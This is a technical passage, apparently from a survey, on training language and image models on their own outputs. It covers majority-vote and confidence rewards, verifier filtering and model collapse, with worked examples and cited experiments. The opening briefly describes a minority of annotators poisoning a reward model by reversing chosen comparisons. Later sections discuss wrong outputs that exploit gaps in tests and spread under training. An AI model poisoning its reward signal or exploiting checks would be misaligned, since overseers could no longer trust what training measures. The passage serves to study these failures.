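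A 20% minority that simply votes could not have done this in the two-kinds example. The attack probably worked here because a reward model trained on people's comparisons did the selecting, so reversing a few well-chosen comparisons could change its score for every picture. The attack also required good knowledge of what honest users like, which a real attacker might not have. Adding real photographs protected only partially, because it pulled the classes back towards equal numbers, whereas the users had wanted airplanes. The pictures showed no clear loss of quality.

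### Majority votes

Replace the human chooser with a majority-vote reward of 1 or 0, and the mathematics barely changes. He and colleagues derive what follows. If p is the total probability of all attempts that end in the majority answer, a full update with penalty strength β gives

p_new = p × exp(1/β) / [p × exp(1/β) + (1 − p)].

The odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), grow by a factor of exp(1/β) in each round. If the majority answer stays the same, p tends to 1, and once p is close to 1, the total probability of all other answers shrinks by nearly the same factor each round.

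Suppose a model gives the wrong answer A with probability 0.45, the right answer B with 0.35 and another wrong answer C with 0.20. Let β = 1, and let the penalty in each round measure the distance from the previous round's model. The table compares voting with an outside check that rewards B.

| Round | A, with voting | B, with voting | A, with outside check | B, with outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
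| Start | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.92 |

If the penalty always measured the distance from the original model, full updates would take A to 0.69 and leave it there. A moving anchor lets the modest push in each round add up to certainty. For the smaller steps of real training, He and colleagues assume that the majority answer's share rises every round, and conclude that it converges to 1. But a share could rise every round and still level off at, say, 80% if the steps shrank quickly enough, so the conclusion also requires that the steps don't shrink that quickly.

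The other assumption, that the majority is stable, holds when the number of attempts is large. With 32 attempts in the example above, B would win the first vote by chance about one time in four. That would raise B to 0.59 and make it the clear favourite in later votes, so the first vote can decide the outcome on close questions.

The effect on a whole set of problems depends on how often the majority answer is right. For example, on 60 of 100 problems a model might give the right answer half the time, with its wrong answers scattered, and on the other 40 it might behave as in the table. Its average accuracy is then 44%. Three rounds of voting raise that to 59%, and the limit is 60%, the share of problems on which the right answer was the most common answer to begin with. Pass@10 drops from 99% to 72% over the same three rounds and also approaches 60%. An internal signal can therefore raise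 accuracy by a third without outside information, but measuring only pass@1 would miss the drop in pass@10.

The calculation treats every problem separately, but in a neural network an update for one problem changes the answers to others. Accuracy only rises in this example, but when He and colleagues trained real models on the models' own votes, it rose and later fell.

### Confidence, and the theory of sharpening

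Voting works only when a program can compare the answers. The probability the model assigns to its own output is a more general internal signal. If the score is the logarithm of that probability, a full update with β = 1 squares every probability and rescales them to sum to 1. In the three-answer example, A rises from 0.45 to 0.55, C falls to 0.11, and B hardly changes at first.

That example treats each answer as a single output, but a language model assigns a likelihood to each whole text. Suppose the right answer has a total probability of 60%, spread over a thousand different write-ups that are each below 5%, and one wrong answer always appears in the same short form, with a probability of 5%. A vote adds up the thousand write-ups and favours the right answer, but the likelihood score favours the wrong one because it compares single texts.

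Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, developed the main theory of how such signals sharpen a model. Their theorems use the likelihood of the whole response as the score. A model can need training to produce its own most likely response because generating one token at a time doesn't reliably find it. Suppose the first token is X with probability 0.6 and Y with probability 0.4. After X, ten continuations are equally likely, so each full response has a probability of 0.06. After Y, one continuation has a probability of 0.9, so that full response has a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, starts with X and misses the response that is six times as likely.

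Finding a model's most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for every model, but computing the likelihood of a given response is easy. In this sense, a model can recognise a response that it can't readily produce. Huang and colleagues look to this gap for the "hidden knowledge" that sharpening might bring out.

Recognition isn't enough, because the good response also has to turn up. Their measure of this is the coverage coefficient,

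C = average over prompts of 1 / (probability of the model's likeliest response).

If that response has a probability of 1% on every prompt, C is 100, and it takes about 100 samples on average to see it. Because C is an average over prompts, it can hide difficult ones. If the probability is 10% on half the prompts and 0.1% on the other half, C is 505, but the first half needs about 10 samples per prompt and the second about 1,000.

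The simplest method samples many responses per prompt, keeps the likeliest and fine-tunes on it. It needs roughly C/ε samples per prompt, where ε is the fraction of prompts on which failure is acceptable. With C = 100 and ε = 5%, that is on the order of 2,000 samples per prompt, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. Given that many samples, enough prompts, and a class of models flexible enough to imitate the selected responses, the method provably produces a model that puts more than half of its probability on the likeliest response for all but a fraction ε of prompts. That is enough for greedy decoding to find the response.

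Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound. In the worst case, any method that only draws samples from the original model and uses their likelihoods needs a number of samples that grows with C. Reinforcement learning can sometimes avoid this by exploring responses that the original model would rarely give. In one simple class of models it needs exponentially fewer samples, though the researchers call that example quite stylized. The reinforcement learning method also needs the best response to be more likely than the runner-up by a clear margin.

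These theorems guarantee that training finds the response to which the model assigns the highest probability, but they don't guarantee that this response is correct. If it is wrong, successful training makes the model reliably wrong. Experiments are needed to determine whether the most likely responses are any good.

Huang and colleagues drew up to 50 responses per question from several models on mathematics, logic and science questions. Choosing the response with the highest likelihood under the model beat choosing one at random for every combination of model and task. Results against greedy decoding were mixed, though every model improved on at least one task. Majority voting generally did better than choosing by likelihood. Choosing by likelihood sometimes became less accurate as the number of samples grew, either because the model was too weak for its likelihoods to be informative or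 because the most likely response was a short one that skipped the reasoning.

They also found that correct responses had higher likelihoods than incorrect ones. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because easy questions would produce responses that are both likelier and more often correct, even if likelihood were useless for choosing between two answers to the same question. The comparison with random choice doesn't have this problem.

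Fine-tuning on the selected responses gave the model part of the gain from selection. On the MATH problems, Phi-3.5-Mini, a small model from Microsoft, scored about 19% higher in relative terms than its original version with greedy decoding. On GSM8k, a set of primary-school problems, the gain was about 2%. These figures are on the high side because the researchers trained only on combinations where selection had already looked promising and reported the best checkpoint from each run. They also cover only one round. The theory gives no reason to expect much from a second, since there is little left to sharpen once a model gives its likeliest response most of the time.

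### Whether a model can teach itself anything

A well-known objection says that all of this must be futile, because a model can't learn from its own outputs anything that it didn't already contain. The objection rests on a theorem, the data-processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Let X be the facts about the world, Y the first model and Z any later model in the loop. If the model's own votes or confidence do the selecting, later models depend on the world only through the first one, plus some random numbers that carry no information about it. Later models therefore can't contain more information about the world than the first did. Huang and colleagues accept this, and describe self-improvement as extracting knowledge that is already there.

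The premise fails for loops in which people choose among the outputs. A choice among four pictures can provide up to two bits of information. Most of that information is about the person's taste, but someone who rejects a picture of a six-fingered hand also conveys that hands normally have five fingers. A developer who compares checkpoints on a test with known answers and keeps the best one also adds a little outside information, even if the training used none.

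Where the premise does hold, the conclusion is too narrow to support the objection, because a model can become more accurate without gaining information. A model that answers every yes-or-no question wrong contains as much information about the answers as one that is always right, since reversing its answers would make them all correct. In the example with 100 problems, voting raised accuracy from 44% to 59% without adding information. The right answer was already the model's most common answer on 60 problems, and the loop only made the model give it more often.

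The inequality hardly restricts anything in mathematics. A large number determines its prime factors, so finding them takes computation but no further information. A model that knows the rules of arithmetic could in principle work out answers that appear nowhere in its training data. Its limits are computation and its ability to tell right results from wrong ones.

The theorem does limit how accurate a model can be about facts that can't be worked out by reasoning. If someone generates a random ten-digit code after a model's training data ends, voting can't raise the chance of naming it above one in ten billion. Nor can voting help predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run, if existing knowledge doesn't favour one outcome. More generally, no later model can on average do better on such questions than an ideal guesser with unlimited time to study the first model.

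Real loops stop well below that ceiling. An ideal guesser might notice that the model is always wrong about a certain kind of question and reverse its answers. A majority vote can't do that, and its accuracy can't exceed the share of questions on which the first model's most frequent answer was right.

The inequality also allows information to be lost, and sharpening does lose it. In the three-answer example, the first model gave B a probability of 35%, which was a sign that A might be wrong. After three rounds of voting, that probability is down to 4%. Suppose B is correct and an answer key then becomes available. A batch of 32 attempts from the first model would almost certainly have contained a correct solution to train on, while a batch from the new model has about a 30% chance of containing none.

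## Theory of filtering by an outside check

An outside check can improve a model beyond making it reliable at giving the answers it already gave most often, which is the most a majority vote can do. A program crash or a measurement that disagrees with a prediction provides information that the model's own distribution lacks, so the data-processing inequality no longer limits later models to the information in the first one.

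A single accept-or-reject verdict provides at most one bit of information, and less if the check is unreliable. A rejection also doesn't reveal the right answer, so the model still has to produce that itself.

### The odds of being right

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, and a check accepts 90% of its right outputs and 30% of its wrong ones. The odds of being right start at 2 to 3. Right outputs pass three times as often as wrong ones, so the odds among accepted outputs are 2 to 1. If the next model reproduces that mix exactly, it is right 67% of the time. Each further round multiplies the odds by 3, so accuracy rises to 86% and then 95%.

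Under these assumptions, even a poor check that accepts 50% of right outputs and 45% of wrong ones reaches 95%, but it needs about 31 rounds instead of three.

The calculation assumes that all wrong outputs are equally likely to pass. But 5 percentage points of the initial 60% might share an error that always passes the check. For example, they could be programs that fail on an empty list when no test includes one.

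| Round | Right | Ordinary errors | Error that always passes | Share of all wrong outputs that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 55% | 5% | 36% |
| 1 | 63% | 29% | 9% | 46% |
| 2 | 77% | 12% | 12% | 65% |
| 3 | 82% | 4% | 14% | 84% |
| 4 | 83% | 1% | 16% | 94% |
| 20 | 49% | 0% | 51% | 100% |

For four rounds the loop seems to work nearly as well as before, because it is removing the ordinary errors. After that, the outputs left are either right or contain the undetected error. The check passes 90% of the right outputs and all of those with the error, so the ratio of right outputs to wrong ones falls by a tenth every round. By round 50, only about 4% of outputs are right.

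Accuracy declines only because the check rejects some right outputs. If it accepted all of them, the undetected error could not become more common relative to them, and accuracy would level off at 89%. In general, an error displaces right outputs only if the check accepts it more often than it accepts them.

Like most of the theory of preference filtering, all of this assumes that each model reproduces the kept mix exactly.

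### A verifier with a centre and a radius

A verifier can also be slightly off in the same direction in all its judgments. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case in linear regression. The task is to estimate the unknown coefficients θ* in y = x·θ* + noise, where x is a list of inputs and y is the output. The first estimate comes from real data. In each round, the current estimate generates new values of y, the verifier accepts or rejects each point, and a least-squares fit to the accepted points gives the next estimate. The loop discards all earlier data.

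The verifier has a centre θ_c and a radius r, and accepts a point if

|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c,

where σ_c is an allowance for noise. A smaller radius makes it more selective. Its bias is the distance between its centre and the truth. Yi and colleagues assume that the truth lies within the radius, so the verifier's knowledge is imprecise but not false.

With suitably chosen inputs, the problem splits into separate one-dimensional problems. Each involves estimating the mean of a bell curve when the verifier keeps only samples inside an interval. Suppose the true mean is 0, the variance is 1 and the interval runs from −1 to 1. If the first estimate is 0.3, the interval cuts off more high samples than low ones, and the average of the rest, which becomes the next estimate, is only about 0.09. With unlimited samples, each round reduces the estimate's distance from the centre of the interval to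 roughly 29% of its previous value.

The next table gives approximate expected squared errors when the first estimate comes from ten real observations. The interval is always 2 wide, but its centre varies.

| Centre of the interval | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the truth) | 0.100 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.029 | 0.034 | 0.040 |
| 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.089 | 0.135 | 0.160 |

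The filter reduces variance by removing most of the random error in the first estimate, but adds bias by pulling the estimate towards the filter's centre. With the centre at 0.2, the first round gives the best result, and later rounds lose some of the gain. With the centre at 0.4, one round still helps slightly, but the loop ends with a worse estimate than it started with.

Yi and colleagues' first theorem gives the error after one round. In each direction it is approximately σ² (the noise variance) times

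m₂/n₁ + m₁² + (m₂² + m₁m₃)/μ²,

compared with σ²/μ² for the estimate from real data. Here n₁ is the number of accepted samples, and μ² measures how much real data bears on that direction. The three m's describe a standard bell curve after the verifier has cut off its tails: m₁ is its mean, m₂ its variance (always below 1) and m₃ its skew. An unbiased verifier has m₁ = m₃ = 0, so with enough synthetic samples it always helps. For a biased one, the term m₁² doesn't shrink however much data there is. The verifier centred at 0.2 cuts the error by more than two thirds when there are ten real observations, but with 1,000 it makes the error about twenty times larger.

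The second theorem covers the long run:

E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) × E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + pσ² × Σ ρ^(2(k−j)−1)/n_j,

where θ_k is the estimate after k rounds, p is the number of coefficients, n_j is the number of accepted samples per direction in round j, the sum runs from j = 0 to k − 1, and ρ is a constant below 1. The first term fades as the rounds go by. The second is sampling noise, which vanishes if the number of samples keeps growing. The estimate therefore converges to θ_c, which Yi and colleagues call the verifier's "knowledge center", much as a loop of human picks converges to whatever the choosers like best.

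The radius affects only how fast the estimate converges. In the bell-curve example, each round leaves 29% of the remaining distance to the verifier's center with an interval of ±1, and 97% with an interval of ±3. Without a verifier, the estimate drifts instead of converging.

Repeated filtering can lead a model to a wrong estimate even if the verifier is never wrong. Suppose the true mean is 0 and the verifier relies on the true statement that the mean lies between −0.6 and 1.4. This statement doesn't favor 0.4 over other values in the interval, but repeated filtering still moves the model's estimate to 0.4, because rejections on the two sides balance there. If the interval has an upper limit but no lower one, they never balance, and Yi and colleagues prove that the estimate eventually falls below any bound.

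### Tests on digits and news summaries

In simulations with eight coefficients and a biased verifier, the estimates did converge to the verifier's centre over 60 rounds, and they converged faster when the verifier was more selective. Yi and colleagues then tried two kinds of generative model.

The first model was a variational autoencoder that generates images of handwritten digits. It was trained on only 500 real images from MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images. The verifier was a discriminator, a network that estimates how likely an image is to be real. After each round, the researchers kept the highest-scoring 10% of new images of each digit and retrained the model on them. They selected separately for each digit so that the easy digits wouldn't make up most of the training data.

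Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures image quality by comparing statistics of generated and real images, and is lower when they match better. After 40 rounds, the best filtered model reached an FID of 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a model trained directly on all 60,000 real images, while unfiltered loops degraded severely. However, the verifier used for filtering had been trained on all 60,000 images, so the loop was recovering information from real data that the generator had not been trained on. With verifiers trained on fewer images, quality plateaued early or declined. When the generator also started from all 60,000 images, filtering still prevented collapse but no longer improved FID.

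A second measure, the negative ELBO, reflects how improbable real test images are under the model, so again lower is better. It improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, ending at about 111, against 92.12 for the model trained on everything. FID kept improving over the same rounds. The digits were getting sharper while the model was getting worse at representing the full range of real handwriting, probably because the discriminator tended to reject digits that were hard for the model to generate.

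The second test used SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, and XSUM, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 12.5% of the training set. In each of 15 rounds, the model then summarised the training articles, and the researchers kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones, as measured by ROUGE-1. With filtering, the model's test score rose for several rounds and then levelled off, while without it the score fluctuated around its starting value.

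The summarization experiment supports the theory less strongly than the digit experiment does. Its filter used the reference summaries for the whole training set, eight times as many as the first model had trained on, and the final test rewarded the same word overlap as the filter. The plateau fits the theory, but it would also appear if the model ran out of better summaries to produce. The experiment had no biased verifier, so it couldn't test the predicted reversal.

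### A threshold for the generator's errors

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, find an abrupt threshold where Yi and colleagues find gradual change. In their theory, a generator assigns one of two labels to each data point and is wrong with probability p. A verifier keeps right labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. A linear classifier, which separates the two groups with a flat boundary, then trains on the labels that remain. With unlimited data, the outcome depends on whether p is above or below

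p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

Below p*, the classifier agrees with the best possible one on every point. Above it, the classifier learns the exact opposite and scores 0%.

At p = p*, exactly half of the kept labels are right. With φ = 90% and ψ = 30%, p* is 75%, so a generator that is wrong 60% of the time would produce a perfect classifier in one round. The same numbers gave 67% accuracy in the odds example, which assumes that the next model copies the proportions of right and wrong labels. A linear classifier instead averages over vast numbers of conflicting labels, so it learns the majority label everywhere. A language model that always gives its most probable answer is closer to the linear classifier, and one that samples at random is closer to the odds example.

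The sharp jump requires unlimited data and a verifier that decides on each example independently. In simulations with limited data, accuracy changed more smoothly. One weak verifier gave its best results with about 10,000 selected examples. Using more examples made the results worse, perhaps because extra data averages out random errors but not the verifier's own errors.

Feng and colleagues also trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to calculate the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices, which are easy to verify. Its answers were accurate to within 1% for 20.2% of matrices. When a search kept 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was accurate for 60.4% of matrices, but choosing among them by the model's own probabilities gave an accurate answer for only 19.2%.

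Without filtering, new models trained on up to 10 million generated answers did worse than the original, even though the original had trained on only 200,000 examples. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. With noisier filters, a higher p* meant better results. New models began to beat the original at a p* of about 0.65, which the researchers call close to the original's error rate. But that rate was about 0.80, and the theorem puts accuracy at zero for any p* below it. The formula was therefore useful for ranking verifiers but poor at predicting the threshold, perhaps because a predicted eigenvalue can be wrong in many ways, while a label can be wrong in only one.

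The last experiment shows that a better model can be a worse verifier. The researchers had Llama-2, a language model from Meta, summarise news articles, then selected summaries for training in several ways. Selecting by overlap with human summaries worked best, producing a model that beat one trained on the entire human-written set. Selection by the newer Llama-3, which wrote better summaries itself, worked about as well as random choice. Selection by Llama-2's own confidence did better and improved on the original model. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the additional news articles, which were themselves new information, and to a preference for summaries that are easy to learn from. By their formula, a verifier's value depends on both its quality and how its errors relate to the generator's.

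### How little outside data has to be right

A verifier can't help with a problem that the model never solves. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) adds a second outside source for such problems, called a weak labeler. It supplies new answers, and only a fraction β of them has to be right, where β can be any number above zero.

In each round, the model answers every prompt k times, and a quality function selects the correct answers without error for the training set. If a prompt gets no correct answer, it goes to the labeler, whose answer enters the training set unchecked. The labeler's answers together have a fixed weight α. The next model trains on everything collected so far.

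The proof adapts boosting, which combines many barely useful classifiers into an accurate one by concentrating on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. The set of unsolved prompts shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − β per round. As it shrinks, the labeler spreads its fixed weight over fewer prompts, so a newly found right answer soon outweighs all the earlier wrong ones for its prompt. The next model then gives that answer with a probability of at least β, one of the k attempts produces it, and the quality function adds it again in every later round.

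To answer correctly with probability 1 − ε, the loop needs at most about

T = ln(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1

rounds. With ε and α both at 5%, that is 58 rounds if a tenth of the labeler's answers are right, and 570 if only one in a hundred is. For 7,000 prompts, the theorem also requires about 170 attempts per prompt in each round in the first case and about 2,150 in the second.

So 99% of the labeler's answers can be wrong, but only because the quality function is always right. Amin and colleagues note that anyone who could apply that function to the labeler's answers would not need a loop, since they could ask repeatedly and keep only the correct answers. They reply that automatic checkers often work better on model output than on human answers. The labeler must also get the same fraction right on any set of prompts, including the hardest ones left at the end, which is a harder condition to meet.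 They concede that people asked to solve only those leftover prompts would probably do far worse, but expect improved model drafts to help them.

They tested the method on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. On GSM8k, test accuracy started at 21.9%. After five rounds it was 15.3% without a filter, 37.1% with the filter alone and 44.6% with both the filter and the labeler. The labeler was the original Gemma model, which made extra attempts at the unsolved problems and used the answer key to find the correct ones, so it added more search but no new source of knowledge. When it worked on randomly chosen problems instead, accuracy was 42.0%. Most of the labeler's benefit therefore came from the additional samples, and about a third came from focusing on hard problems. On a set of Python exercises with only 374 training problems, the labeler made little difference to test scores.

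### What the three theories assume

| | Yi and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Amin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Estimate coefficients | Assign one of two labels | Answer a fixed set of prompts |
| Errors of the check | Consistent pull towards its centre | Accepts some wrong labels and rejects some right ones | None |
| How the next model learns | Least-squares fit to the newest accepted data | Linear fit to unlimited data | Exact copy of the proportions in all data so far |
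| Rounds | Many | One | Many |
| Outcome | The verifier's centre | Entirely right or entirely wrong | Right on nearly every prompt |

The papers' conclusions seem contradictory mainly because their checks differ. If Amin and colleagues' quality function wrongly accepted a particular answer, the prompt would count as solved and never reach the labeler, so no later round would correct the error. Feng and colleagues allow for a fallible verifier but stop after one round, before its errors can accumulate. Yi and colleagues study a fallible verifier over many rounds, but only in a model where "better" means closer to a single true set of coefficients. They acknowledge that natural language may have no single true model to converge to.

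### Random errors and the formula for J

For reinforcement learning, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reduce a verifier's reliability to one number, known in statistics as Youden's index:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects. In the first odds example, these rates are 0.3 and 0.1, so J = 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6. Right outputs there receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.3, so J is the difference between the two average rewards.

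Rad and colleagues study GRPO, a common training method that scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem. They find that the share p of wrong outputs changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so its sign decides the direction. If J is above zero, accuracy rises towards 100%. At zero it only drifts, and below zero it falls towards 0%. When the researchers added random errors to the tests in a programming task, accuracy rose or fell as the sign of J predicted.

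By this analysis, noise in the check slows training but doesn't change the final result. A check with J = 0.5, for example, needs roughly twice as much computation as a perfect one. The delay can get much longer near the end of training. Reducing the error from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the training time by about three if the check never rejects right outputs, and by about ten if it sometimes does. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that with a fixed budget or a KL penalty, random errors also lower the final accuracy.

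Even with a perfect check, the model's success rate rises about 130 times more slowly on a problem it solves 1% of the time than on one it solves half the time. GRPO also increases the share of whichever correct method was most common at the start until it displaces the others, whereas a simple filter leaves the proportions of correct methods unchanged.

The prediction holds only for random errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if its probability depends only on whether the output is right. The rates of such errors stay constant during training. A systematic error depends on some other property of the output, so its rate changes as the model learns to produce or avoid that property. In the example with the undetected error, J starts at 0.54, which would predict steady progress, but falls to −0.04 by the fifth round, although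 the check hasn't changed.

Rad and colleagues allow for this by treating their equation as the direction of learning at each moment. Measuring J on the current model's outputs still shows whether the next step will help, but a measurement taken before training can't show where the loop will end. Egashira and colleagues confirm in experiments that a low initial error rate doesn't rule out collapse.

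Errors that pass a check do not always spread. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests with real gaps and found that wrong programs did not become more common during training. According to Gupta and Joshi, no theory equivalent to Rad and colleagues' yet covers errors that a model can learn to exploit.

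## Experiments: models trained on their own votes and confidence

Researchers have trained language models on the models' own majority votes since at least 2022, when Jiaxin Huang and colleagues published *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. They sampled several solutions to each question, took the most common final answer as the label, and fine-tuned the model on the solutions that ended in it. Such work usually stopped after one or a few rounds, as Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. Newer methods use the vote as a reward in reinforcement learning and take a fresh vote at every training step, so one run can amount to hundreds of rounds.

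### Large gains without an answer key

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on the test problems they were later graded on, but without the answers. They called this test-time reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model wrote 64 solutions to determine the majority answer, then trained on 32 of them, with a reward for matching that answer.

The table gives the percentage of single attempts that were correct before and after training. The Qwen models come from Alibaba.

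| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

AIME and AMC are American school mathematics competitions, and MATH-500 is a sample of the MATH problems. Gains on these three benchmarks were much larger than on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, where six models improved by about 2 points on average. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points and small changes mean little. Models that solved almost none of its problems gained little or nothing. Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, for example, fell from 0.8% to zero, as one would expect if the right answer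 almost never wins the vote.

Training on one benchmark also improved scores on the others. The trained models were more accurate on a single attempt than the original models were with majority voting. That would be impossible if each question's answers depended only on the votes for that question, as the theory of voting assumes.

A model's confidence can replace the vote. The best-known reward of this kind, self-certainty, is the average over an answer's tokens of

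D(U ‖ p),

where p is the model's prediction for the next token and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The further the predictions are from uniform, the higher the reward.

### Collapse in longer runs

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own votes and tested it on competition problems that weren't in the training data. When trained on MATH or older AIME problems, it did about as well as a copy trained on the true answers, and both roughly doubled the original model's score. When trained on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, it matched the copy at first, but its score peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. The copy kept improving, and the self-trained model's peak was about 75% of the copy's final score. The self-trained model declined similarly when trained on MATH for more than two passes through the data.

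The model's agreement with itself and its KL divergence from the original model both rose sharply just as its accuracy fell. Its outputs had become almost random tokens followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. This could happen because the reward depended only on agreement, and a model that gives every problem the same answer agrees with itself perfectly.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes the same outcome on science questions. After 846 steps of training on votes, Qwen2.5-3B answered 0 to unrelated problems. When asked how to prepare a sucrose solution, it correctly worked out that 68.4 grams were needed, then gave 0 as its final answer.

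He et al. made the broadest comparison. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 DAPO problems and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Early in training, majority-vote rewards matched or beat rewards based on true answers on all three tests. After that, the model's agreement with itself kept rising while its accuracy fell. They varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the strength of the KL penalty and the number of attempts per problem. Accuracy eventually declined in nearly every setting, and the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

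### How different rewards fail

The same study compared five internal signals, each with separately tuned settings.

| Reward | What it measures | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Whether the final answer is the most common one | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | How far next-token predictions are from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | The product of the token probabilities | Answers became too short |
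| Trajectory-level entropy | The average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Repetitive text |
| Token-level entropy | How low the entropy of the predictions is | Repetitive text |

Rewarding a solution's total probability favors short answers. A solution of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 95%, has a total probability of about 0.6%. One of 20 tokens at 90% each has a total probability of about 12%, so it receives about 20 times the reward even though the model was less sure of each token. Averaging the log-probability over the tokens removes the advantage of being short, but it favors repetitive answers. Adding 300 tokens of repetition at 99.9% each to the long solution raises its average log-probability from −0.051 to −0.014.

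He and colleagues suggest that averaging would probably fix the probability reward's preference for short answers. But their trajectory-level reward is already an average log-probability, and it failed because the model learned to repeat itself. The two rewards that declined slowly, voting and self-certainty, avoid the crudest of these shortcuts. A vote doesn't depend on how a solution is worded, and He and colleagues consider self-certainty less aggressive than maximising probability directly.

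How long a run lasts before failing also depends on the model. With majority-vote rewards, Llama-3.1-8B failed within 40 steps, while a version fine-tuned on example answers improved before it collapsed. Qwen2.5-1.5B failed by step 200, but a version fine-tuned on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, remained stable throughout.

He and colleagues propose using this to test which models are worth training with true answers. They define the "model collapse step" as the training step at which the accuracy of the self-assigned rewards falls below 1%. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from training on true answers. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training, and it predicted the gains better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 did.

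Seven models is a small sample. In the fast version of the test, three collapsed within 22 steps and the other four after 112 or more, so the correlation may mostly reflect a difference between two groups of models. The researchers also say the test needs no true answers, which is puzzling because they define reward accuracy by comparison with the rewards true answers would give. Someone without an answer key would have to detect the collapse some other way, perhaps from a jump in KL divergence.

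### Training on a single problem

He and colleagues ran 25 training runs, each on a single MATH-500 problem for 100 passes, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. In 22 of them, the model's confidence changed, but its greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong. The greedy answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the two problems that improved, the model's most confident sample was usually correct even though its greedy answer was not.

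This is close to what the theory of sharpening predicts. But in another experiment, the researchers trained the model on six problems, one at a time, for which its most confident sample was usually wrong. Training made the model more confident in those wrong answers, but in every case it also learned to solve two problems it hadn't trained on. Those two had also gone from wrong to right in the earlier single-problem runs, so they were probably unusually easy to correct. Training on a wrong answer can therefore help on other problems, but this experiment can't show how often.

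Whether models collapsed depended on the number of training problems. In runs of 600 steps, models trained on 32 or 128 DAPO problems stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. Across three repeats per size, none of the 32-problem runs collapsed and all of the 512-problem runs did. Training on the 40 AMC problems was also stable, which helps explain why TTRL works on small test sets.

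He and colleagues think that a model trained on only a few problems memorises their answers without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the model's KL divergence from the original was only 0.057, about half the figure for 512 problems. Another likely reason is that once all attempts at a problem agree, GRPO's relative scores are all zero and the model stops changing.

The most extreme test used 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answer was never right, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved. Correct labels can't have caused the improvement, because there were hardly any.

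### When wrong votes cancel out

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation of how training on wrong votes can help. Each training step adds up the parameter changes computed from many questions and applies the total to the same model. With 64 to 128 questions in a step, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own question, and the effect of wrong votes depends on whether those on different questions push the model in the same direction.

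To test this, the researchers calculated the updates that votes and true answers would each produce from the same samples. They compared the directions of the two updates by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine averaged only 0.5 to 0.6 for a single question, but it rose as they added more questions. Even two updates based on true answers differ if they come from different questions, so they corrected for that. The corrected cosines for three Qwen and two Llama models were between 0.997 and 1.013, with values above 1 due to estimation error.

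The reason is that vectors add up very differently if they share a direction. If B vectors have length 1 and an average cosine of ρ with one another, the squared length of their sum is

B × (1 + (B − 1)ρ).

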